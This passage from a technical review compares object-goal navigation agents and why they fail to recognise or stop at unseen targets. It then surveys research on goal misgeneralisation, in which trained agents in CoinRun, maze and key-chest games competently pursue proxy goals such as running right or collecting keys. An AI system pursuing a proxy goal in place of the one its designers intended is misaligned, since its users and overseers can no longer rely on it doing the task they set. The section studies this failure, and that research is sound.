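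The network first applies *target attention*, which gives some objects more weight than others. It multiplies the target's vector and each object's vector by the same learned weights, then takes the dot product of the two results as a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these to average the objects' features. A siamese stage then processes the average and the target with shared weights and computes the absolute difference between the results.

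The subtraction is useful because it can make all targets look alike. Leave out the learned weights and use the short embedding of the toaster again. The target is (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 3, 4, 0). If a small toaster appears on the left, it might enter as (0.2, 0.5, 0.05, 3, 4, 0), and the difference is

$$(0.3,\; 0,\; 0.2,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

The word part has cancelled out, so the result would be identical if the agent were looking for a mug and saw one in the same place. An agent that has learned to turn and approach until all the numbers are close to zero can do the same for a toaster, even if it has never trained on one.

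TDANet succeeded in 74.7% of episodes with trained targets and 62.5% with unseen ones on the 18/4 split, and in 77.1% and 53.4% on the 14/8 split. Lian and Zhang also tested the network with each of its two parts removed. Without attention, it averaged all objects equally. The success rates below are for the 18/4 split, in percent.

| Parts in use | Trained targets | Unseen targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
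| Neither | 42.1 | 8.1 | 34.0 |
| Subtraction only | 56.5 | 17.0 | 39.5 |
| Attention only | 63.3 | 14.2 | 49.1 |
| Both | 74.7 | 62.5 | 12.2 |

The best evidence that comparison itself helps with new targets comes from network versions that share their detections, training set-up and test episodes. Adding the subtraction to a network with attention raised success by 11.4 points on trained targets and by 48.3 points on unseen ones. In a separate test with all 22 classes as training targets, it raised success by only 2.5 points. An agent hardly needs the subtraction for targets it has trained on, since it can learn what to do for each of them separately.

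The attention-only version also shows that including the target in the input isn't enough. That agent received the toaster's box and label but still found unseen targets in only 14.2% of episodes, little more than random actions achieve. It had to match the label to the target itself, and had learned to do this for only 18 labels. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the detector or simulator had already done the matching, because the extra input never contained any other object's box.

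Subtraction without attention fails because it compares the target with the average of the objects in view. Suppose that a single number represents each object's word, the target is 5, and the picture contains two other objects with the numbers 2 and 8. Their average is 5, so the difference is zero and the target seems to be in view. Lian and Zhang show a real case in which the subtraction-only agent turned away from the pillow it was looking for, even though the pillow was in view.

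### The towel and the toilet paper

Attention can pick the wrong object. *Difference-Based Relational Learning* (Qi and Zhang, 2026) describes an episode in which TDANet was searching for toilet paper, a target not seen in training. It gave a high weight to a towel and went the wrong way.

Lian and Zhang attribute this error to the towel's similar appearance, but TDANet receives only words and boxes, so the cause must lie in the two words, the boxes, or what the network had learned to do with them. TDANet's attention scores are dot products, so another object can score higher than the target itself. Suppose the learned weights turn toilet paper into (1, 2) and the towel into (2, 3). When toilet paper is the target, it scores 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and the towel scores 1·2 + 2·3 = 8, so softmax gives the towel 95% of the weight. Cosine similarity would prevent this, because no object can score higher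 than the target does with itself. Training can correct the weights for trained targets, but nothing in it corrects them for toilet paper, which was not a training target. In the pictures that Lian and Zhang show for an agent trained on all 22 classes, the target always has the highest score.

The towel was a trained target in both splits, so the agent may have gone to it because it had earned rewards for finding towels. It may also have gone there because towels and toilet paper belong in the same part of a bathroom. One episode isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

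### Comparing every object

The agent that Qi and Zhang propose, T-DRN, compares the target with each object before it averages anything. Let V_i be the 303 numbers for object i and V_t those for the target. The network computes

$$x_i = \sigma(W_v V_i + b_v), \qquad x_t = \sigma(W_v V_t + b_v), \qquad d_i = \left| W x_i - W x_t \right|$$

where W_v, b_v and W are learned weights and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A small network processes each d_i, and only then does T-DRN average over all objects. In the example with the numbers 2 and 8, the differences from 5 are 3 and 3, so their average is 3 and the false alarm disappears.

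Without σ, an object to the left of the centre would give the same result as one equally far to the right, because an absolute difference has no sign. With it, one number can measure how far an object is to the left and another how far it is to the right. But with σ, the word part cancels exactly only if the network keeps words and positions in separate numbers, which the design permits but doesn't enforce.

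T-DRN also adds a buffer that holds the averaged comparisons from the current and previous steps. This helps when the camera turns and an object leaves view.

On unseen targets, T-DRN succeeded in 71.9% of episodes on the 18/4 split and 62.7% on the 14/8 split, about 9 points more than TDANet on each. SPL was nearly the same for both agents, at 25.3% each on the 18/4 split, so T-DRN found more targets but did not take shorter routes overall. Qi and Zhang don't report success rates for trained targets, so T-DRN's gap between trained and unseen targets cannot be calculated.

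It is also uncertain how much of the 9 points comes from the comparison. In simulation, changing only the buffer length moved success on the 18/4 split from 54.1% with ten steps to 61.2% with five, 65.4% with three and 71.9% with two. Success with three or five steps is within 3 points of TDANet's 62.5%, and with ten steps it is 8.4 points lower than TDANet's.

Qi and Zhang tested versions without the comparison only on a real robot, with 39 trials per version. With neither the comparison nor the buffer, the robot found its target 3 times. It succeeded 7 times with the buffer alone, 20 times with the comparison alone and 25 times with both. The comparison clearly matters, since it added 17 successes without the buffer and 18 with it. But TDANet, which uses attention followed by subtraction, succeeded 21 times in the same setting, so comparing every object was no better without the buffer.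 Even the full system's lead of 4 trials over TDANet could be chance. The trials included no trained targets, so they can't separate a benefit for new targets from better navigation in general.

A further test in simulation compared averaging over all objects with averaging over only the few most similar to the target. Success was 62.7% with all objects and between 22.8% and 39.2% with the closest two to seven. The target itself should be among the closest whenever it is visible, so the loss suggests that the agent relies heavily on the other objects to work out where to go. (The result doesn't count against TDANet's attention, which gives every object some weight and scored 53.4% on the 14/8 split.)

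### Seven times as much training

Success on the four unseen targets of the 18/4 split appears to have risen from 28.6% with SSNet to 62.5% with TDANet and 71.9% with T-DRN. Comparing SSNet with TDANet is not a fair test of their designs, because SSNet trained for 900,000 episodes and TDANet, like T-DRN, for 6,000,000. According to Zhao and colleagues, SSNet was still improving when its training ended. The 2024 and 2026 tables repeat the 2022 figures for SSNet, MJOLNIR and the simple baseline, so these older agents never got the longer training. They also never got the target's own bounding box, which Lian and Zhang list first among their reasons for TDANet's lead.

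TDANet's lead over the other methods compared with T-DRN is based on the same older figures, whereas the comparison between TDANet and T-DRN uses agents with equal numbers of episodes. Both comparisons use only four kinds of object, so a single easy or difficult kind can shift the average by several points.

In these tests, SSNet and TDANet also received the correct box and label from the simulator for every object included in their input. Their performance gaps between seen and unseen targets therefore exclude recognition errors and measure only how well a policy uses correct labels. A real robot needs a detector that knows the new class. In the robot trials, TDANet used the YOLOv7 detector and succeeded 53.8% of the time.

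Such figures mean little outside their own set-up. For example, Zhao and colleagues list EmbCLIP, an agent that uses CLIP's image features, at 8.1% on unseen classes. That figure comes from a test with different rooms and targets from their own, and they warn that their comparison with it is not rigorous. *Aligning Knowledge Graph with Visual Perception for Object-goal Navigation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 44.1% for the same agent in AI2-THOR with six unseen classes.

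### Keeping the class information

Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach to SSNet. Their agent, AKGVP, receives image features, an embedding of the target's name and a graph of the objects typical of each part of a room. These are the kinds of input that Zhao and colleagues had removed. The difference from older agents is that CLIP produces both the image features and the name embeddings, and its pretraining has already placed pictures and matching words close together. The relation between a new word and its picture therefore doesn't have to come from navigation training. (It also means that CLIP has very likely seen many pictures of the "unseen" objects.)

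AKGVP succeeded in 76.8% of episodes when all 22 object classes were training targets, and in 69.5% when it trained on 16 classes and was tested on the other six. The network of Zhu and colleagues fell much further, from 58.8% to 19.3%. The two tests use different sets of objects and separately trained agents, so these drops only approximate the gap between seen and unseen targets.

Much of AKGVP's result depends on an added method that estimates how far the agent's past experience biases its choice of action, then removes that bias. Without this correction, the agent scored 73.6% in the ordinary test and 51.8% on new classes. Adding it raised the score by 3 points on familiar classes and by almost 18 on new ones. This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that agents rely too heavily on what they learned about their training classes, even though AKGVP keeps the inputs they blamed for this.

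## Recognising the target and stopping at it

Unlike SSNet and TDANet in their simulated tests, agents in HM3D-OVON have to recognise their targets themselves. When they fail on unseen targets, they have often already come close to one.

### What DAgRL does when it fails

Yokoyama and colleagues sorted the failures of DAgRL by what the agent did. The table shows how often each failure occurred, in percent.

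| Failure | Trained targets | Near-synonyms | Unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never called STOP | 19.5 | 25.5 | 37.3 |
| Never called STOP and ignored the target (part of the row above) | 2.6 | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Reached the target, left and stopped elsewhere | 2.2 | 11.4 | 17.8 |

The agent ignored unseen targets more than six times as often as trained ones, and it was eight times as likely to reach an unseen target and then stop somewhere else. Together, these two failures (the top and bottom rows) rose by 33.4 points. Success fell by only 23.0 points, so some other kind of failure must have become less common.

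Yokoyama and colleagues also name stopping at a wrong object as a large cause of failure in all three groups, but their figure for it is doubtful. They give the same range, 16.8% to 20.5%, for these stops and for episodes in which the agent never saw the target. Subtracting episodes with ignored targets from all episodes without a STOP leaves 16.9%, 16.9% and 20.5% for the three groups. These values fit the range for never seeing the target, so the range given for wrong stops may be a copying error.

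In *OVSegDT*, Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues (2025) reclassified DAgRL's failures on unseen targets and found that the agent stopped at a wrong object in 12.8% of episodes. It ignored the target far more often than in the earlier analysis (33.0%) and moved away from it less often (8.6%). The two analyses evidently separate these failures differently, but both show that the agent often has the target in front of it and doesn't stop.

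### Adding a detector to DAgRL

Yokoyama and colleagues' hybrid system, DAgRL+OD, explores with DAgRL but uses VLFM's detector to recognise the target and a separate policy to approach it. This doubled success on unseen targets and raised SPL from 7.9% to 19.9%, while SPL on trained targets stayed at about 21%. DAgRL's exploration was therefore good enough to bring many more unseen targets into view than the agent stopped at. The experiment can't show whether DAgRL had failed to recognise these targets or failed to approach them properly, because the hybrid replaced both abilities at once.

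### Reaching the target without stopping

The problem also occurs outside simulation. Robohub's *visual navigation to objects in real homes* reports that an end-to-end agent tested in real homes succeeded only 23% of the time and sometimes failed to stop in front of targets in plain sight.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of the failure on unseen targets comes from poor *goal grounding*, the ability to judge from the current view whether the target is visible and how far away it is. They trained the same vision-language model twice on demonstrations from HM3D-OVON. One agent received camera pictures and its own earlier actions. The other also received a short text at every step that correctly stated which objects were in view and the distance to the target. The table shows how their 3,000 episodes with unseen targets ended.

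| Outcome | Camera only | With correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came within 0.25 m, stopped in the wrong place | 183 | 0 |
| Came within 0.25 m, never stopped | 536 | 139 |
| Never came that close, stopped in the wrong place | 507 | 0 |
| Never came that close, never stopped | 205 | 182 |

The camera-only agent came within 0.25 metres of a target in 76% of episodes and succeeded in 52%. With the correct text, success rose to 89%.

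Fewer failures to stop at the target after reaching it, the problem Liu and colleagues emphasise, account for only about half of the improvement (580 of the 1,110 additional successes). The other 530 came from reaching the target more often. Most of the camera-only agent's failures to reach the target were also recognition errors, since in 507 of those 712 episodes it stopped somewhere else first. The clearest cases of poor search are episodes in which the agent neither reached the target nor stopped, and their number barely changed, from 205 to 182.

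Stopping is also hard when the target isn't a new category. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), agents followed route instructions through unfamiliar buildings. An *oracle stop*, which ends the episode once the agent is close enough to the goal, raised success from 53.6% to 72.5%. Tuning the threshold for the agent's own stop decision would have added an estimated 1.1 points at best. About a third of episodes ended before the agent had made any decision within 3 metres of the goal.

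### One STOP per demonstration

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to what the agent learns from the demonstrations. The expert program explores the same way for every target until a target object comes into view, so a demonstration with a chair as its target also teaches the agent how to search for a toaster. But each demonstration contains only one STOP, at the end and always at an object from a trained category. The agent has to learn from this one action what the target looks like and how close it must get before stopping. The full training set has about 80 pictures per demonstration, so roughly one action in 80 is a STOP.

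The agent in *VISOR* (Taioli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes down its reasoning and then either stops or chooses a marked spot in a panoramic picture to walk to. STOP was the right answer in only 1,698 of 36,170 training examples. Because these examples were so rare, the agent almost never stopped after reinforcement learning on this set, although its written reasoning remained coherent. The researchers had to build a training set with equal numbers of stopping and non-stopping examples.

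The rarity of STOP in demonstrations can't by itself explain why agents do worse on unseen targets, because STOP is just as rare in demonstrations for trained ones. In HM3D-OVON, an oracle stop helped the VISOR agent about equally with both, raising its success from 21.7% to 27.3% on the benchmark's trained categories and from 22.0% to 28.5% on unseen ones. However, this agent had trained on detailed descriptions of particular objects, so the benchmark's division into trained and unseen categories means less for it. Explaining a gap also requires the other half of Liu and colleagues' argument, that every STOP example comes from a trained category.

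They did not vary the number of STOP examples or the number of categories with such examples, so their explanation remains an inference. They also mention the possibility that fine-tuning a vision-language model on actions damages what it already knew about objects and words. This could also leave an agent able to search but unable to recognise new targets.

### Separate models for seeing and acting

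StopWatch, the system that Liu and colleagues built on this diagnosis, divides the work between two models.

1. The perception model receives recent camera pictures and the name of the target. It predicts which objects are in view, up to 16 of them, and how far away the target is.
2. The system turns the prediction into a short text with the list of objects, whether the target is visible, and one of five distance ranges from "<0.5m" to ">4m", or "not seen".
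3. The policy model reads the pictures and texts from the episode so far and chooses the next action.

In one episode, the target was a flower vase. From step 57, the perception model detected a vase within half a metre, and the policy stopped at step 60. LightNav-0, an end-to-end system, came just as close to the vase at step 40 but turned away and eventually stopped 7.4 metres from it.

The two models train separately on labels that the simulated buildings already contain. Every picture in a demonstration therefore trains recognition, whereas behaviour cloning learns recognition only from the final STOP. The labels also name objects that are never targets in training. This is probably a large advantage, but it means that the perception model may have already learned the names and appearance of some "unseen" targets.

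Liu and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The table gives success rates in percent under their corrected scoring.

| Text that the policy reads | Who writes it | Trained targets | Unseen targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7 | 63.6 | 9.1 |
| Objects and distance | The policy itself | 64.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Objects only | Separate model | 76.5 | 68.7 | 7.8 |
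| Distance only | Separate model | 73.4 | 60.1 | 13.3 |
| Objects and distance | Separate model | 77.6 | 69.6 | 8.0 |

When a single model wrote the text and then acted, success on unseen targets was 12.9 points lower than with no text. That model also recognised fewer of the targets in view, 70.0% compared with 77.9% for the separate perception model. This probably explains part of the lower success, but the experiment doesn't show whether having to write also made the model worse at choosing actions.

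The separate perception model raised success by 6.0 points on unseen targets and by 4.9 on trained ones, so the gap narrowed only from 9.1 to 8.0 points. Some of this improvement may come from extra capacity, since the perception model has twice as many weights as the policy and receives pictures with more than four times as many pixels.

### Why 52% became 63.6%

An agent without grounding text succeeded in 52% of episodes in the diagnosis and 63.6% in the ablation, probably mainly because the two used different sets of episodes. The diagnosis covers all 3,000 episodes with unseen targets, including those with faulty labels, whereas the ablation covers the 2,309 that remained after the audit. If the agent in the diagnosis failed all 691 excluded episodes, its 1,569 successes would be 68% of the remaining 2,309, so the exclusions could explain the whole difference. Training may also have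 contributed. The agent in the diagnosis trained for 20,000 updates on HM3D-OVON alone, while the final StopWatch policy trained for 40,000 on three collections of buildings. Liu and colleagues do not specify how the 63.6% agent was trained.

The faulty episodes also exaggerate the benefit of correct text in the diagnosis. Suppose a label wrongly identifies a cupboard as a wardrobe. An agent that relies on its camera has no reason to stop there, but an agent given the "correct" text is directed to the cupboard, because that text comes from the same labels as the scoring. On the audited episodes, success was 63.6% without text and 91.6% with correct text, a gain of 28 points, compared with 37 in the diagnosis. The 28-point gain is still much larger than the improvement from predicted text.

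### Better perception with the same policy

The policy reads plain text, so Liu and colleagues could replace the perception model without retraining the policy. The table compares four models on unseen targets. In these tests the policy received the true distance whenever the model correctly reported the target, so success depends mainly on recognising objects. The object score falls when a model omits objects or lists objects that are not in the labels.

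| Perception model | Visible targets reported (%) | Object score | Success (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without further training | 83.2 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7 | 57.8 | 72.9 | 6.4 |
| StopWatch's own model | 77.9 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 58.6 | 81.4 | 9.3–16.6 |

GPT-6 Astra missed few targets and had the highest success rate without any training for the task, but it was at least nine times slower than StopWatch's own model. StopWatch's model missed the most targets but still came second, because it reported fewer objects that were not there. A false report can end an episode immediately if the policy stops, whereas an agent that misses the target in one picture may notice it in the next. With entirely correct text, the same policy succeeded in 91.1% of episodes, about 10 points more than with GPT-6 Astra.

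Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered StopWatch's success rate. Correcting only the distance, in pictures where the perception model had correctly reported the target, raised success on unseen targets from 69.6% to 78.6%. Correcting the list of objects as well raised it to 91.6%. The expert program succeeded 96% of the time, so better search could add little more.

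Of StopWatch's 703 failures on unseen targets, 34% were stops at which the perception model reported a target that was not in view. In one of these episodes, the agent stopped 13.2 metres from the nearest book because the model had reported one within half a metre. Another 26% were stops at which the model underestimated the distance to a visible target, and in 9% the agent reached the target but the model never reported it. In 13%, the episode failed even though the model's report was correct. Small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books were the most difficult targets. When the agent was given correct text, an object's size mattered much less, which suggests that small objects are hard to recognise but not especially hard to reach.

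Other systems also show that recognising an object is not enough. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the agent can ask a guide to confirm that it has the right object. In every recorded failure, it identified the correct target but stopped too far away. In one case it stopped 0.73 metres from the required position, when the limit was 0.25 metres. *HarnessVLN* (2026) adds a depth camera check before the agent stops. During one search for a picture, the system estimated that the target was 0.40 metres away, but the depth camera measured 4.65 metres. The check rejected the stop, and the agent later succeeded. In another search, the check accepted a reading of 1.20 metres, but the episode failed because the benchmark measured the distance as 2.15 metres.

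### Marking the target in the picture

Zemskova and colleagues used a picture instead of the text that StopWatch uses. Their agent, OVSegDT, has the same inputs as DAgRL plus a *mask*, a black-and-white image in which only the target's pixels are white. A small network turns the mask into 128 numbers, which join the numbers for the camera picture, the target word and the previous action. A transformer then processes the last 100 steps and chooses an action.

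A mask doesn't show the target's category, so it makes all targets look alike, much as TDANet's subtraction does with word embeddings. The position of the white patch shows which way to turn, and its size shows roughly how far away the target is.

The simulator supplied perfect masks for most of OVSegDT's training. When the test also used perfect masks, OVSegDT succeeded in 69.3% of episodes with unseen targets. A real robot would have to get its masks from a recognition model, and when Zemskova and colleagues switched to one called YOLOE, success fell to 28.8%. They then adjusted the confidence YOLOE needed to mark each category of object. The best setting was at least 0.4 for a dishwasher but as little as 0.01 for a book. This raised success to 35.6%, although tuning by category requires some advance knowledge of the targets. Further training with YOLOE's masks raised it to 44.7%. The final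 agent did about as well on trained targets, succeeding in 43.6% of episodes.

The next table shows how episodes with unseen targets failed, in percent of all episodes, as Zemskova and colleagues classified them.

| Failure | DAgRL | OVSegDT, YOLOE masks | OVSegDT, perfect masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the target | 12.0 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Ignored the target | 33.0 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Stopped at a wrong object | 12.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
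| Stopped too far away | 15.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Moved away from the target | 8.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

YOLOE's masks halved the number of ignored targets but hardly changed the number of stops at a wrong object. Perfect masks eliminated those stops, yet the agent still stopped too far away in about a tenth of episodes. A mask's white patch doesn't give the distance directly, since a large wardrobe at 3 metres can fill as many pixels as a small lamp at 1 metre. StopWatch's text includes the distance, which may be one reason its policy came closer to the expert when its input was correct.

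### Learning to use the mask

Zemskova and colleagues added two things to OVSegDT's training because receiving the mask was not enough for the agent to learn to use it well. They rewarded the agent whenever the target filled more of the picture than before, which encourages it to approach the target and look at it. They also trained the agent to reproduce the mask from its own internal representation, so that it could not discard the information.

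All the agents in this comparison that received masks got them from YOLOE. Success on unseen targets was 20.2% without a mask, 26.7% with the mask and the extra exercise but not the reward, 36.9% with the mask and the reward but not the exercise, and 44.7% with all three. Training therefore made a difference of up to 18 points among agents using the same recognition model.

The finished agent depended heavily on the mask. When Zemskova and colleagues left the mask permanently empty, success fell to 0.1%. An empty mask normally means that the target is not in view, and the agent had learned to keep searching when the mask was empty, which helps explain the drop. When they kept the mask but removed the target word, success fell to 12.6%. So the word matters too, perhaps because it helps the agent choose where to search. But the agent had never trained without the word, so the missing input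 may itself have disrupted its behaviour.

### A problem of perception or of its use

StopWatch's remaining problem is mainly perception. When the text improved and the policy stayed the same, success rose from 69.6% to 91.6%. The perception model's output for the scene was correct in only 13% of StopWatch's failures.

End-to-end policies seem to fail partly because the network does not use what it could recognise. Qwen3-VL-4B detected 83.2% of visible targets without any navigation training. The camera-only agent in the diagnosis started from a smaller model of the same family, and in 24% of episodes it came within 0.25 metres of a target but still failed. The smaller model may be much worse at recognising objects, fine-tuning may have damaged this ability, or the network may still recognise the target but choose actions that don't depend on this. Success rates can't distinguish between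 these explanations. A more direct test would be to train a small network to predict from the policy's internal activity whether the target is in view. If it succeeded in episodes where the agent walked past the target, the fault would lie in how the policy uses what it perceives.

OVSegDT gives clearer evidence of a problem with how the agent uses the recognition model's output, because its success varied so much while the model stayed the same. It also shows that problems of recognition and use are hard to separate in a moving agent. Before the final round of training, leaving aside inaccurate masks, YOLOE missed the target in 68.5% of the pictures that contained it. Afterwards the figure was 61.3%, although YOLOE itself had not changed. Zemskova and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to choose routes on which YOLOE could detect the target better.

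The gap between trained and unseen targets depends mostly on whether perception works equally well for both. StopWatch's perception model learned from labelled training buildings, and the gap was 8.0 points. With correct text, it fell to 1.2. OVSegDT had no gap when it used masks from YOLOE, which had learned to recognise objects from other data, but it still failed in more than half of the episodes for each group of targets.

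## Agents that navigate well to the wrong place

When an agent sent to find a toaster walks past one, it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise the toaster or was pursuing something else. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents that receive no target and learn what to do only from reward. Experimenters can train such agents on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, then separate the goals in a test to see which one the agent pursues.

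Koch, Langosco and colleagues did this with four simple video games in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the revised version, Langosco and colleagues adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation" and added a formal definition.

### What counts as pursuing another goal

Let R be the reward that the designers intended and used in training. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this in symbols. If π is the agent's policy and π^R is a policy that maximises R, then

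$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in the new environment}$$

For the household robot that fetches mugs, R pays for reaching the mug and R′ for reaching the spot beside the sink.

The phrase "appears to optimise" is difficult because almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward. A robot that circles in the hallway, for example, would perfectly optimise a reward for circling. Koch and colleagues therefore count something as an agent's goal only if describing the agent as pursuing it helps predict the agent's behaviour. The network doesn't need to represent the goal explicitly.

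The formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded route τ. In the first, an *agent* has some reward R and mostly takes the best action for it. In the second, a *device* follows a fixed table that assigns an action to whatever is directly in front of it. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

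The weights η represent how plausible each reward or table is beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the test and its routes there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

The team checked this on routes in a 20-by-20 grid, where each candidate reward was given for reaching one particular square. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

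| Route | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 99.99% |
| Random steps, except on one memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The calculation separates the misgeneralising route in the second row from the incompetent one in the third, but a script produced all of these routes, and each was a clear example of its type. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible set of candidate rewards. They relied on watching and counting what their trained agents did.

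The definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a related problem in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Theoretical work on misaligned AI often measures performance against the best possible result, and this doesn't distinguish harmful outcomes from merely imperfect ones. They suggest comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, an agent that misses its reward and does nothing else is useless but has done no harm.

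Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They count it as capable if a little further training or a suitable prompt would make it perform the task well. Otherwise they call it a capability failure, even if the agent seems to be pursuing another goal.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is a navigation agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, in a 3D space full of obstacles. In training, a partner that knew the order went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, scoring worse than if it had stood still, although its input included the rewards it had received. When they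 turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places.

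The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. The proxy goal was to reach the right-hand end, which had always earned the reward in training. The agent clearly kept its skill, since it avoided obstacles and reached the end of levels it had never seen. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the picture, however, the agent lost that skill.

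Shah and colleagues reproduced the result with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it must have been hitting coins by chance on its way to the end. Their recordings, in *coinrun videos*, show the agent dodging monsters, reaching the end of the level and staying there until time runs out.

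A success rate alone can hide this failure. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference isn't chance, but an agent that dies less often will pass more coins even if it hasn't learned to seek them. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

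### The corner, the colour and the keys

In the first of two altered mazes, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. Koch and colleagues placed the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training and at random positions in the test. The mouse navigated new mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. As in CoinRun, the proxy was a position, and the agent went there even though the cheese was visible. The team suspects that "go up and to the right" is simpler to learn because it describes the actions directly.

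The second maze removed position as a clue. The agent trained to reach a yellow gem placed at random, and in the test it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it navigated successfully to the yellow star. The proxy was "go to the yellow object". Whether this is the wrong goal depends on the designers' intention, because neither object was the one used in training. It would be wrong for a gem collector and right for a collector of yellow things. (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* later found that such preferences can change with the random seed used in training.)

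The fourth game was a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key, but collecting a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent still found keys and opened chests competently, but it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Koch and colleagues describe the proxy as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

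Keys and chests differs from CoinRun because it had no perfect proxy. An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training. Keys were still easier to learn from, because the agent encountered them more often than rewards. Training reduced the value of a reward by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a detour of 50 steps before the last chest would lose about 5% of that chest's value. An agent that chased the keys in its own inventory lost the chest altogether. It is therefore debatable whether every detour meets the definition's requirement of low reward.

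### Two proxies in one agent

The networks in these experiments had an *actor* output, which chooses actions, and a *critic* output, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The value output in Zhu and colleagues' network does the same job as the critic. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

The researchers first measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the actor went through the wall and continued to the right, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before the agent passed through. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back.

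The critic had thus learned something like "reach the wall", and the actor "move right". The two could not conflict in training because levels ended at the wall. A remedy that corrects only the critic may therefore fail. If the coin was always at the right-hand end, even a critic that had learned the coin's true value might have trained an actor that only moved right.

It also shows how hard it is to infer R′ from behaviour. In an ordinary level, "reach the end", "touch the wall" and "keep moving right" all predict the same route, and only the test with the permeable wall showed which one described the actor. Further tests might well split "keep moving right" into several more goals.

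### One network that seeks both cheese and corner

A single proxy can also be too simple a description of an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the maze experiments that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

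The network reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork in the route, were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork. One could still write down a single R′ that rewards reaching the cheese when it is near and reaching the corner otherwise, but this mostly restates the observations.

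Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

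This evidence helps distinguish a wrong goal from failed recognition. The network computes where the cheese is and uses this information in its choices, so going to the corner doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to detect the cheese. The evidence also suggests that the network is close to being able to do what its designers intended, which Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the cheese itself redirected the mouse more reliably than editing the channels did, so Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

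A policy that people can read would make much of this investigation unnecessary. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests on the input. In a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, people could see from the trained tree, before anyone moved the goal, that the agent had learned to solve only that layout. A tree that chose actions from the pixels of a camera image would be much harder to read.

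### Putting the coin somewhere else

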